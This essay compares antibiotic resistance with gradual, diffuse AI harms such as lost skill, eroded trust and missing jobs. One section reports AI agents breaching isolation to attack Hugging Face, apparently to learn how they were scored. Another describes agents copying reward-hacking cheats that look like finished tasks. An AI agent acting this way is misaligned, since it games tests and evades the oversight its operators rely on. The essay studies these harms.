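A doctor can refuse an unnecessary prescription, but relies on the patient to describe the illness honestly. Contagion Live's *Nearly 30% of US Adults Report Misrepresenting Symptoms to Get Antibiotics* (2026) reports a survey of 959 American adults from early 2026, in which 27.9% said they had at some time exaggerated or invented symptoms to get antibiotics. CIDRAP's *More than a quarter of Americans have misrepresented symptoms to get antibiotics* gives the example of someone who says they have had a cough for two weeks when it has been one. Exaggeration of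 this kind was the most common, but about one in six respondents had invented a symptom. Of those who misreported, 76.9% got antibiotics that way at least once.

The sample was not random, and the researchers treat their estimates as a source of hypotheses. Some people may also have denied exaggerating out of embarrassment. But *Perspectives of Immigrants and Native Dutch on Antibiotic Use* reports that about half of the participants in focus groups in the Netherlands admitted to exaggerating at times, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to the United States.

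People's reasons for misreporting symptoms to get antibiotics suggest that much of it is a mistake, even though it looks like free riding, in which a person takes from the commons while relying on others to hold back. People had most often misreported cold-like symptoms, which antibiotics seldom help, yet 61.8% of those who misreported said they did so partly because only antibiotics were likely to work. Respondents who knew more about antibiotics were less likely to have misreported, and those who thought resistance was a hoax had about twice the odds of having done so. These are correlations, and 61.0% also said they needed to get back to work or other responsibilities, which would be a good selfish reason if the drugs worked. Even so, people who cheat to get a useless drug aren't gaining at others' expense, and correcting their belief would remove their reason to cheat.

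Doctors have their own reasons to give in to patients who want antibiotics. KETR (2018) describes a study of 8,437 online appointments for colds and similar infections, in which patients were happiest when they got an antibiotic, whether or not they needed it. Their ratings counted towards the doctor's overall score. Doctors therefore benefit from prescribing antibiotics, even though they are meant to protect this shared resource.

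Antibiotic use in farming more closely resembles Hardin's pasture. Farmers who give antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster have a small commercial advantage over those who don't, and no sick patient suffers if the practice stops. Ito and colleagues note that the European Union banned the practice, and expect human medicine to be harder to change because it raises more difficult ethical questions.

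### What AI users might be using up

Calling AI use a commons problem requires identifying the shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives the usual definition of a common-pool resource as one that many people share, that renews itself over time, and that is hard to keep users out of. A fishery is a standard example. Effective antibiotics roughly fit this definition because susceptible bacteria can recover when people use a drug less, although prescription rules keep some users out.

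*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that the materials for building AI are commons, including training data, pooled computing power and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of these don't fit the comparison with resistance. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, and the owner of a computing centre can keep others out. Public tests of AI ability, which the article also includes, fit better because a test loses its value once its questions appear in models' training data, though this harms researchers far more than the public.

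Human skill, trust in information and AI developers' safety margins are closer to the harms that worry writers on diffuse AI risk. Authors have worked out the commons argument in detail only for skill, and the tests of the other two are reconstructions.

| Resource | Which uses deplete it? | Can anyone keep users out? | Who is the gatekeeper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective antibiotics | All, including correct ones | Partly, through prescriptions | Doctors, vets and pharmacists |
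| Human skill | Those that replace practice | Hardly, since firms can hire staff trained elsewhere | Employers and licensing bodies |
| Trust in information | Mainly deceptive ones | Hardly, since anyone can publish | Platforms and publishers, in part |
| Safety margins | Each release with too little testing | Yes, if governments license developers | Governments and the developers themselves |

### Human skill

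Lovett (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* that every employer in a profession, including those that train nobody, depends on a shared pool of experts. A firm that replaces a junior post with AI keeps the whole saving, while everyone who will later need experienced staff shares the loss. A firm that keeps training juniors pays for it and may lose them to a competitor. If most firms stop training, the profession eventually runs short of people who can tell when an AI system is wrong, and AI users need those people as much as anyone does.

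Lovett expects a profession to run short of experts only where AI takes over the tasks on which beginners learn and where schools can't easily teach the same skills. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed because beginners learn them largely by physical practice. In experiments, people who perform better with AI often lose the advantage when they have to work without it, but Lovett acknowledges that the depletion of a whole profession is a prediction. It assumes that AI will continue to need human checking. If AI becomes fully reliable, the shortage will matter much less.

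Even a correct antibiotic prescription favours resistant bacteria, but an experienced engineer who gives AI a task she mastered years ago does little or nothing to reduce the supply of skilled engineers. The harm comes when AI does work that a beginner would have learned from. Economists would call much of this a failure to contribute to a public good rather than the overuse of a commons. The incentives are similar, but the remedy is to make firms train people, which doesn't necessarily require anyone to use less AI.

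Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, make a related argument about knowledge in general. When people work out a problem for themselves, they also add a little to what their community knows. An AI system that hands them the answer removes much of their reason to make the effort, so the shared knowledge suffers. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the argument to an equation, G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe. Here G is this year's stock of general knowledge, G′ is next year's, δ is the share that is lost or goes out of date, e is average human effort, and λ is how much that effort adds.

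The stock of general knowledge settles where the yearly loss equals the yearly addition, at G = λe/δ. In an invented example where δ and λ are both 0.1 and effort is 0.8, the stock settles at 0.8. If AI halves people's effort, the stock gradually falls to 0.4. It could then fall further, because general knowledge makes particular facts useful, so people with less of it gain less from finding things out and have less reason to make the effort. Past some point, this cycle can continue until little general knowledge remains.

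This collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves. According to Kallel and El Louadi, Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how much people cut back, and the amount probably differs between fields. Professional standards or curiosity may keep people working things out. Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That assumption is hard to defend when AI does a growing share of the leading labs' research.

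The evidence is suggestive at best. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be thinking less, or they may be doing the same thinking in private chats, where they still benefit from it but add nothing to the public record. Workers who save time with AI may also spend that time on harder problems that others can learn from.

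The results resemble the prescribing game in that the best outcome lies between no use and the maximum. Acemoglu and colleagues find that beyond some level of accuracy, better AI advice can make society worse off. According to a summary from MIT, the policy that follows is a temporary moratorium on AI agents to let public knowledge recover, and then a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. A cap is also less selective than a prescription, which withholds a drug from some patients and leaves it at full strength for the rest. It would make AI worse for everyone, including people whose use does no harm. Better ways of pooling human knowledge would help without making AI worse, much as infection control reduces the harm from resistance without denying anyone treatment.

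### Trust and safety margins

Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario depends on the loss of public trust, though she does not analyse trust as a commons. A political campaign that spreads a convincing fake video may gain votes, but it gives everyone a little more reason to doubt genuine videos. In this respect it is like the pasture, but most uses of AI, such as correcting the spelling in a report, don't deceive anyone. The harm comes from a minority of uses that many people already regard as wrong, which makes it more like dumping waste in a river than taking a prescribed antibiotic. Laws against fraud and defamation already cover some of these uses but are difficult to enforce.

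Trust also differs from antibiotics in that people can own some of it. A newspaper that checks its videos can build a reputation that fakes elsewhere don't entirely destroy, and has a commercial reason to protect it. Foster and Grundmann point out that nobody can divide up the effectiveness of antibiotics, so a careful patient can't keep a private supply of working penicillin. But a general suspicion of all sources would hurt the careful newspaper too. A decline in trust also isn't always a loss, since people who believe every video they see would be better off trusting less.

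In the case of safety margins, suppose several AI companies are about to release similar models, and each could test its own for another two months. A company that waits loses customers to the others, while the risk from an untested model falls largely on the public. Each company therefore has a reason to cut its testing, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. The herders have the same incentive, but the safety margin isn't a shared stock, because each company sets its own.

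The companies do share one resource, which is the public's willingness to let them operate. An accident at one nuclear plant led some countries to restrict the whole industry, and a disaster caused by one AI company could lead to restrictions on its rivals too. Every company therefore has an interest in the others' safety. But this applies mainly to sudden accidents that people can trace to a company. Gradual harms to employment or trust would have no obvious culprit, so they would put less pressure on the companies to restrain one another.

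### A few developers and over a billion users

Resistance builds up from the decisions of millions of prescribers, patients and farmers, whereas a handful of companies make the leading AI systems. The prescribing game can show why the number of players matters. Colman and colleagues treat each doctor as too small to affect resistance. An extension not in their paper replaces the doctors with n equally large health services, each choosing how much to prescribe. A service that prescribes more helps its patients but also noticeably raises q, which makes the drugs work less well for them. The two effects balance when each service treats a share n/(n + 1) of its patients.

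A single service would treat half, which is the best level for everyone. Two would treat two-thirds, five about 83%, and thousands almost 100%. Even without coordinating, five large services would avoid more than half of the loss that selfish prescribing causes, because each suffers from a fifth of the resistance it creates. They would also find it far easier than a million doctors would to make an agreement and notice if someone broke it.

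AI companies would behave like these health services only if they suffered from the harm themselves. They do suffer to some extent when an accident threatens the whole industry, but a company that sells AI to law firms loses little if there is a shortage of experienced lawyers twenty years later. For human skill and public trust, the relevant players are the people and firms that decide how to use AI. More than a billion people use it, so their number is closer to that of antibiotic users, and each has almost no effect on the total harm.

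Developers could still act as gatekeepers for their users. A developer can change the rules for hundreds of millions of people in a day, while a doctor decides about one patient at a time. But a developer can't examine users the way a doctor examines patients. A request to draft a contract looks the same whether it comes from a senior lawyer saving time or a trainee who needed the practice. Users can also misdescribe their situation, as patients do. In the American survey, 11.6% of those who had misreported symptoms said they had learned what to say from an AI chatbot.

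A developer has a stronger commercial reason than most doctors to allow more use, since it usually earns more when people use its product more. A strict developer would also lose users to a lenient one, or to models that anyone can download and run without supervision. Similarly, pharmacies in many countries sell antibiotics without a prescription. Employers and licensing bodies are probably better placed than developers to protect human skill, because they know who is a beginner. A medical board can require trainees to diagnose a certain number of patients unaided before they qualify. Lovett finds the governance gap widest in professions without strong licensing, where no comparable body can set such a rule.

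## Are AI harms as hidden and delayed as resistance?

People can protect a shared resource only if someone notices that it is running down. The most direct comparison of antibiotic resistance and AI risk on this point is Stewart's 2023 report for the research group AI Impacts. It focuses on the 1940s, when penicillin was new and its discoverer, Alexander Fleming, was warning that bacteria could become resistant to it. Stewart concludes that people had better information about whether their actions made resistance better or worse than they have for AI risk, and that scientists agreed more about resistance than they now do about AI.

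But Stewart was thinking mainly of AI systems more intelligent than people, and several of the answers change for harms that build up from many ordinary uses.

### Stewart's five features

Stewart compares the two cases on timing, novelty, scientific concern, complexity of prediction and feedback. The list comes from Katja Grace's 2015 study of the physicist Leo Szilard and the danger of nuclear weapons.

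Timing is the number of years between the warning and the serious harm. Fleming gave his warning in his 1945 Nobel lecture, three years after researchers first saw penicillin-resistant infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections. Within a few more years, most *S. aureus* infections in hospitals were resistant. By the late 1960s, more than 80% were resistant, both in and outside hospitals, and companies were finding fewer new antibiotics. Stewart dates the urgent problem from then, which gives at least 20 years of warning, but admits that resistance never crossed a clear line. For AI, Stewart counts from the first Singularity Summit, a 2006 conference, and finds the warning times comparable. Stewart sees the gradual growth of resistance as the main difference from AI risk. But diffuse AI risk is gradual by definition, so in this respect it is closer to resistance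 than the risk Stewart had in mind.

On novelty, Stewart cites a 1931 paper about cases of syphilis that didn't respond to arsphenamine, an early antimicrobial drug. According to the paper, doctors disagreed about whether the cause was a change in the drug, a change in the bacterium, or "some peculiarity of the host". The last explanation is close to the body misconception, so what is now a public error was once an open question among doctors. Researchers had settled the question for penicillin by 1942, when they had shown in the laboratory that *S. aureus* became resistant after repeated exposure.

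Stewart considers AI the more novel threat because nobody can study a superhuman intelligence in a laboratory. This difficulty matters less for diffuse AI risk, which involves existing systems and harms with precedents, such as automation and propaganda. However, researchers can't run the same economy with and without AI, the way they can grow bacteria with and without penicillin in a laboratory.

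The evidence on scientific concern is weaker than Stewart's conclusion suggests. In 1947 the British health minister told Parliament that the experts he had consulted were unanimous about the danger of selling penicillin freely, but he had consulted only four, including Fleming. Stewart compares this with a 2022 survey in which 18% of machine learning experts said that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, was not a real problem or not an important one. If 18% of bacteriologists had been unconcerned in 1947, there would still have been a 45% chance that four chosen at random were all concerned (0.82⁴ = 0.45). Stewart also relies on the laboratory evidence, and acknowledges that there seems to be no 1940s survey of scientists.

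Scientists who agreed that resistance was real could also disagree about how bad it would become. In 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka found that resistant bacteria could become treatable again after contact with treatable strains, and argued that the gloomier predictions should be reconsidered. Few researchers worked on resistance in the 1940s and even fewer in the 1950s, when new antibiotics were arriving quickly, and interest surged only when the discoveries slowed down.

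*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a more recent survey of 2,778 researchers from late 2023, found that just over half called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. The researchers agreed more about some gradual harms. For example, 86% thought that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and large majorities thought the same about economic inequality and authoritarian control. Expert disagreement about alignment is therefore weak evidence about whether experts take diffuse AI risk seriously. The survey is three years old, and opinions may have changed in either direction.

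The complexity of a prediction depends on how many separate things a forecaster has to get right. Fleming had to foresee that resistance would spread beyond the few bacteria in which researchers had seen it, that penicillin would become plentiful, that companies would make a form people could swallow, and that patients would misuse it. In 1944 one physician thought penicillin posed less danger of resistance than older drugs did, because patients would find it too difficult to give themselves.

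Stewart counts Fleming's prediction as correct, but the dates in the report suggest that it missed the main early route to resistance. Fleming warned about an "ignorant man" who would buy penicillin and take too little. Oral penicillin didn't go on sale until 1951, when most *S. aureus* infections in hospitals were already resistant. Some people used penicillin snuff and lozenges in the 1940s, but hospital staff gave most of the drug by injection. Resistance therefore became common first where professionals were in charge. Fleming also couldn't have known that antibiotics make livestock grow faster. Researchers discovered this by accident in 1949, and it created an enormous new use for the drugs.

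People forecasting diffuse AI risk face the same difficulty and have less theory to rely on. The theory of natural selection gave Fleming good reason to expect resistance in other bacteria, but no comparably reliable theory predicts how employers, voters and students will respond to AI. A warning focused on careless users could also miss harm from competent ones, such as a well-run firm that replaces its trainees with software that does their work well.

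Feedback on resistance came quickly in the laboratory but slowly everywhere else. No study seems to have measured how common resistant strains were outside hospitals until 1957, and hardly anyone noticed the bacteriologist Mary Barber's hospital trials of restricted antibiotic use. Britain allowed farmers to put antibiotics in animal feed in 1953, but an official inquiry didn't call for a partial ban until 16 years later. Stewart thinks this was fast enough to avoid the worst outcome because resistance grew slowly. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly information arrives compared with how quickly the harm grows.

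Stewart does not establish that AI harms are more hidden or delayed than resistance. When discussing feedback, Stewart leaves the comparison open because it depends on how fast AI develops, but later concludes that resistance had "much better feedback loops". The answer also depends on the harm. A software company learns within hours that an AI agent has deleted a customer's files, but it may take years to learn that its junior engineers never became good engineers.

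Stewart found no surveys of the public from the 1940s either, so nobody can say how many people at the time thought their own bodies became resistant, or whether Fleming's lecture changed what they believed. The five features describe what experts and governments had to work with, not whether the public could see the problem.

### Why the figures don't show a trend

Even a government that counts resistant infections can struggle to tell whether they are becoming more common. In October 2026, the *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats Report* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that the bacteria and fungi it covers cause 9.7 million infections and 50,800 deaths a year in the United States. The headline figures in CDC's *2019 Antibiotic Resistance Threats Report* were 2.8 million infections and 35,000 deaths. Infections seem to have more than tripled, and deaths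 to have risen by 45%.

The agency warns against this comparison. CDC's *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats* explains that methods and data sources changed substantially for all but one of the organisms it covers. The new total includes milder infections with two kinds of streptococcus, while the old one counted only invasive ones. It also includes *Clostridioides difficile* (*C. diff*), a gut bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have killed its competitors. The 2019 headline figure left *C. diff* out.

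With *C. diff* included, the 2019 figures were more than 3 million infections and 48,000 deaths, so the apparent rise in deaths shrinks from 45% to about 6%. Even that 6% isn't a reliable trend, because the agency now counts *C. diff* patients who never went to hospital. The number of infections still triples, but the added infections seem much less dangerous on average. The 2019 headline figures imply one death for every 80 infections and the new figures imply one for every 190, as one would expect after adding many mild cases.

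CIDRAP's *CDC report shows rise in drug-resistant infections, deaths in US* quotes officials who say some of the increase is real. Methods stayed the same only for *Candida auris*, which caused 4,523 infections in 2023, ten times as many as in 2019. But *C. auris* is a fungus, so the clearest trend in the report isn't about antibiotic resistance. For bacteria, the article cites a separate study in which the incidence of carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales, a dangerous group, rose by 18% in US hospitals over the same four years.

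An earlier pair of CDC reports was just as easy to misread. The agency's estimate of annual deaths rose from at least 23,000 in 2013 to 35,000 in 2019, yet it credited better prevention with reducing deaths by 18% over roughly the same period. Both can be true only if the 2013 estimate was much too low. An 18% fall to 35,000 must have started at about 43,000, nearly twice that estimate.

The figures also arrive late. The 2026 estimates describe infections in 2023. Until they came out, policymakers had to use the previous ones. In August 2026, a briefing for members of Congress, the Joint Economic Committee Minority's *A Public Health Crisis and Broken Market, "Superbugs" Cost the United States* (2026), still gave 2.8 million infections and 35,000 deaths as the latest estimate. The agency now plans to publish new figures at least every two years.

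England's yearly data show a different obstacle. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026), antibiotic use in the National Health Service (NHS) fell by 10.7% between 2019 and 2025, from 17.8 to 15.9 daily doses per 1,000 people. That total excludes private prescriptions from pharmacies, but at 0.48 doses in 2025 they were too few to offset the fall. Over the same period, resistant bloodstream infections rose by 16.8%, from 18,086 to 21,129.

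Resistant infections might have risen faster without restraint, so these figures don't show that it failed. About half of the cases were in people over 74, so an ageing population would add to the total even if bacteria did not change. The rise also slowed from 9.3% in 2024 to 3.2% in 2025, although a single year is too short to credit lower antibiotic use for the slowdown. But a patient or doctor who had used fewer antibiotics since 2019 would have seen only the problem getting worse.

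The benefit of restraint may be too small to notice anyway. If the worldwide estimate by Singer and colleagues is roughly right, a 10% cut in antibiotic use is associated with about 3% fewer deaths attributable to resistance. In England, 2,399 people died in 2024 with a resistant infection from one large group of bacteria. Even if the 3% applied to all of these deaths, there would be only about 72 fewer. The total fell by 81 between 2024 and 2025, and the agency described it as "broadly level". Six years of restraint could therefore have saved dozens of lives a year without visibly changing the statistics.

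### Jobs that nobody filled

The best-documented candidate for a hidden AI harm is a shortage of white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

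The researchers found that employers had never hired the missing workers, which makes the harm difficult to see. A worker who loses a job knows what happened and can often name the employer's reason, but a graduate who sends out 80 applications and hears nothing cannot know which of those jobs would have existed without AI, or whether a stronger candidate got them. The relatives of a patient who dies with a resistant infection can be just as unsure of the cause.

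As with deaths attributable to resistance, the size of the harm depends on a comparison with something that didn't happen, in this case employment continuing on its old trend. The result is very sensitive to the choice of trend. If white-collar employment growth would have slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019 for some other reason, there would be no gap to explain.

The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible reasons. In February the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dated the losses in finance, information and business services from late 2022, and listed pandemic overhiring and streamlining as causes alongside automation. That date counts against AI as the main cause of the early losses, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022 and companies needed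 time to reorganise around it.

Other findings point more directly to AI. In industries that use it widely, the share of job postings for beginners was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the broader economy hardly changed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Interest rates are less likely to explain a change concentrated in exposed subjects, because they affect the whole economy. They are still a possible explanation, because high rates and the end of the pandemic boom hit technology companies particularly hard, and those companies hire many graduates in exposed subjects.

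A laboratory can test the bacteria from one patient and show within days that a drug no longer works on them, but the total number of resistant infections is hard to count. Job losses show up in payroll data within weeks, but no test can show that AI eliminated a particular vacancy. This could make the harm to employment easier to notice than resistance but also easier to dispute, because people can blame interest rates instead and nobody can currently prove them wrong.

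The delay also depends on the harm. If AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, researchers found signs of it within four years of ChatGPT's release, whereas penicillin resistance outside hospitals took much longer to measure. The loss of expertise that Lovett predicts would take longer to appear. Irwin and Brown note the report's warning that young workers could miss the experience they need to advance. A beginner whom a firm doesn't hire in 2026 might have become senior there in the late 2030s, and the firm's output might not suffer until then. A firm that kept training beginners would be in the position of the English doctors, because it would pay for the training now and wait many years for evidence that it had helped.

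### Do visible incidents help?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a highly visible harm. In August, the evaluation group METR published an independent investigation, which found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

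An explanation and a lawsuit followed the event within about four months. Investigators could read what the agents had written to one another, which is a better record than any epidemiologist has of how a resistant strain reached a hospital ward. So the claim that AI offers worse feedback than resistance looks mistaken for incidents of this kind.

But such an incident reveals little about gradual harms, so whether it helps with them depends on how it affects public attention. It could make people more willing to believe that AI causes harm in general. It could also draw concern away from slower problems, as coverage of sepsis seems to have drawn concern away from resistance.

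Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested something close to the second possibility in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias, which suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

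A study of a real crisis found a similar result for climate change. In *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed British residents before and during the pandemic. They found little sign that COVID-19 had displaced concern about the climate, even though it had killed tens of thousands of people in Britain by the second survey.

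Both studies are evidence against the idea that a dramatic danger makes people forget a slow one. They don't show that it draws attention *to* the slow one, and neither involves a real AI incident. They also measure what people tell researchers, and people can easily say they are very worried about two things. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments limited time, so an incident could still displace gradual harms from the news and from legislation while leaving private concern unchanged. That may be what happened to resistance during the pandemic. The late 1960s are a more encouraging precedent. Stewart describes a sharp rise in research and media attention in those years, and in 1966 *Look* magazine introduced the word "superbug". No single outbreak seems to have caused the rise, but it came more than 20 years after Fleming's warning.

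### Cheating that spreads between agents

Resistance is hard to contain partly because it spreads between carriers, and AI agents that work together can also spread bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

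The result fits Chassang's comparison between agents that share methods and bacteria that exchange plasmids. An agent that would almost never have thought of cheating can copy it from a neighbour, so tests on isolated agents would make the problem look rare. The cheating is also hidden from the person who ordered the work, because a successful cheat looks like a finished task. The habit carried over to new tasks, as a resistance gene stays with a bacterium that moves to a new host.

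The analogy does not extend to selection pressure, because no agents died or reproduced in Vaid's experiments. Agents changed their own behaviour after watching others, and rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, so cheating spread even when it earned nothing. This is closer to the misconception that a patient's body becomes resistant than to how resistance actually works, because the individual agents themselves changed.

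These differences mostly make the spread easier to stop. A company can shut down a group of agents, delete the messages and files through which they influenced one another, and start again with fresh copies of the same model. Nobody can do that with the bacteria in a city's hospitals. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on 256 agents as often as they like, whereas Britain had only one farming industry from which to learn about antibiotics in feed. The advantage would shrink if developers trained new models on records of agents that had cheated, because every copy of a new model might then tend to cheat from the start. It would also shrink if agents from many companies worked together, since no one company could reset them all.

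### Which features carry over

AI harms differ in how hidden and delayed they are, so the table below covers diffuse AI risk in general and notes where one harm differs from the rest. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and do not appear in this form in any of the sources.

| Feature of antibiotic resistance | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The harm grows gradually, with no clear starting point | Yes | Diffuse AI risk is gradual by definition, although it may grow faster than resistance did. |
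| Serious harm comes decades after the first warning | Partly | Effects on hiring may have appeared within four years, but a shortage of experienced staff would take a decade or more. |
| Victims don't know what harmed them | Yes | An applicant cannot tell whether AI removed a vacancy, just as a family may not know that an infection was resistant. |
| A test can identify the cause in a single case | No | A laboratory can test a patient's bacteria, but nothing comparable exists for an unfilled job or a loss of trust. |
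| Totals are late and hard to compare | Partly | Employment figures are frequent and consistent. Skill and trust have no standard measure. |
| Restraint brings no quick, visible reward | Partly | A company soon sees whether it has fixed a faulty agent, but a firm that keeps training beginners waits years for the benefit. |
| Few striking events draw attention to the problem | Partly | AI produces striking incidents and investigators explain them quickly, but the incidents reveal little about gradual harms. |
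| The problem spreads between carriers | Partly | Agents copy cheating from one another, but by imitation and without selection, and developers can reset them. |
| An established theory predicts the harm | No | Natural selection explains why heavy antibiotic use favours resistance. Forecasts of AI's effects on society depend on how people and firms respond. |
| Experts broadly agree that the problem is real | Partly | Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were seriously concerned about misinformation and inequality, but economists still disagree about how much AI has reduced hiring. |

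## Does the public misunderstand AI in a comparable way?

The misconception that the body becomes resistant to antibiotics leads people to attribute the danger to their own past use of the drugs, when anyone can catch resistant bacteria. A comparable misconception about AI would be one about how it works that leads people to misjudge where its risks come from. Many people wrongly think a chatbot looks up its answers, but this mainly affects how much they trust the answers. The belief that careful users are safe would do more to keep people from noticing diffuse AI risk, and recent surveys measure it only indirectly.

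### What people think a chatbot does

The Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults in August 2025 and published the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of those data, reports that 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Far fewer knew how chatbots do this. The pollsters asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt and offered four answers.

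| Answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned (counted as correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on what a human in the background writes | 6% |

The 28% who answered correctly is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. But people weren't choosing at random, since nearly half chose the database and hardly anyone chose the hidden human. Regular users of AI did no better, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database. Users see only a question and an answer, which fit both the correct explanation and the database one, just as a patient whose antibiotic fails can't tell whether the body or the bacteria changed.

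This question is fairer than WHO's statement about the body because people had to choose between explanations, so a tendency to agree can't account for the result. But the four shares add up to 100%, so people who didn't know apparently had to guess, and a database is a sensible guess for anyone who has used a search engine.

The same survey asked what it means for AI to "hallucinate". About half of respondents (51%) knew that it means making things up, while 21% thought it means the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it means too many questions overwhelm the AI. People can know that chatbots invent facts without knowing the technical term, much as they can know about resistant bacteria without recognising "AMR", so the reanalysis goes too far in concluding that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Non-users did slightly better than users (52% against 49%), which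 the reanalysis calls surprising, but the three-point gap is well within the survey's margin of error.

Since 72% of respondents chose a wrong explanation of how AI produces answers, at least 23% must have known what "hallucination" means despite getting this wrong. People can evidently learn that AI can make things up without learning how it works, just as many learned to finish a course of antibiotics without learning what becomes resistant.

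### How wrong the database answer is

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces an answer by doing this over and over. The answer the Searchlight survey counted as correct describes this well. But *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) also lists "just autocomplete" as a misconception, because the phrase describes how developers train a model, not everything the finished product does. Many chatbots also search the web or a company's files, add what they find to the user's question, and run other software. A respondent who has watched a chatbot search the web and list its sources has some reason to say it looks things up.

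"The exact answer in a database" is still wrong even when a chatbot has found the right page, because it composes its answer word by word and can misreport what the page says. The mistake can also lead people to check for the wrong kind of error. When an encyclopedia has a bad entry, every reader sees the same error, and an editor can correct it. A chatbot can instead invent a court case that appears in no document. Someone who thinks the chatbot looks up its answers in a database might ask whether the database is up to date rather than check whether the case exists.

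Another of the survey's wrong answers is partly true. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% of respondents correctly said that it read huge amounts of text, 33% said that programmers wrote rules, and 23% said that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Millions is probably too many, but as Lin explains, developers do train models further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Respondents who chose the last option mistook this additional training for the main way AI learns to write.

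The reanalysis of the Searchlight data raises the possibility that the database idea makes people trust chatbots too much, but nobody seems to have shown that it does. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults online in December 2025 and found that between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots to be accurate at least "somewhat" on health, legal matters, elections, climate change and public services. They didn't ask how people thought chatbots work, so the survey can't link trust to mistaken ideas about how they work. "Somewhat" also indicates only limited trust, and the respondents trusted experts and ordinary online search more on most topics. Nearly 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study of the British public that Enock and Margetts cite, so the sample probably overstates the public's trust.

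People can also keep misunderstanding AI even when they use it often. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that one in nine people who use AI this way every day say they have never seen it hallucinate. Perhaps they ask easy questions or don't check the answers.

The database idea has a serious weakness as a counterpart to the body misconception, which makes a shared danger look private. The danger that the database idea leads people to misjudge, believing a false answer, was already largely private. Correcting the idea would teach people to check what a chatbot tells them, but they wouldn't learn what happens to a profession that stops training beginners. That would be the same whether chatbots predicted words or looked them up.

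### Where people think the harm comes from

Surveys that ask separately about society and the respondent come closer to the antibiotic question. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what the impact of AI would be over the next 20 years "on society" and then "on you, personally" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

| Expected impact | On society | On you, personally |
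|---|---|---|
| Negative | 40% | 31% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 27% |
| Positive | 16% | 23% |
| Not sure | 13% | 19% |

At least 9% of Americans must have expected AI to be bad for society but not for themselves. The published results don't show how each person answered both questions, so the true share could be much higher. Other countries show a similar gap. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. In four of the six, more people expected generative AI to make their own lives better than worse. Pessimists about its effect on society clearly outnumbered optimists in three of the six, including the United States.

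This gap isn't necessarily a mistake, though it resembles the belief of the 63% in WHO's survey who thought that correct use of antibiotics kept them safe. A technology can be bad for society by badly hurting a minority, and then most people who expect to escape harm will be right. More than a fifth of the Pew sample had retired and can't lose a job to AI. The gap also doesn't show that people feel protected by how they use AI, since they could expect to be safe because of their age, occupation or optimism. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people, yet they were more likely to expect a negative effect on themselves.

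Of the Pew respondents, 71% thought that increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and only 3% thought it would become more secure. The question was about everyone's use of AI, so the 71% evidently realise that other people's use can affect them.

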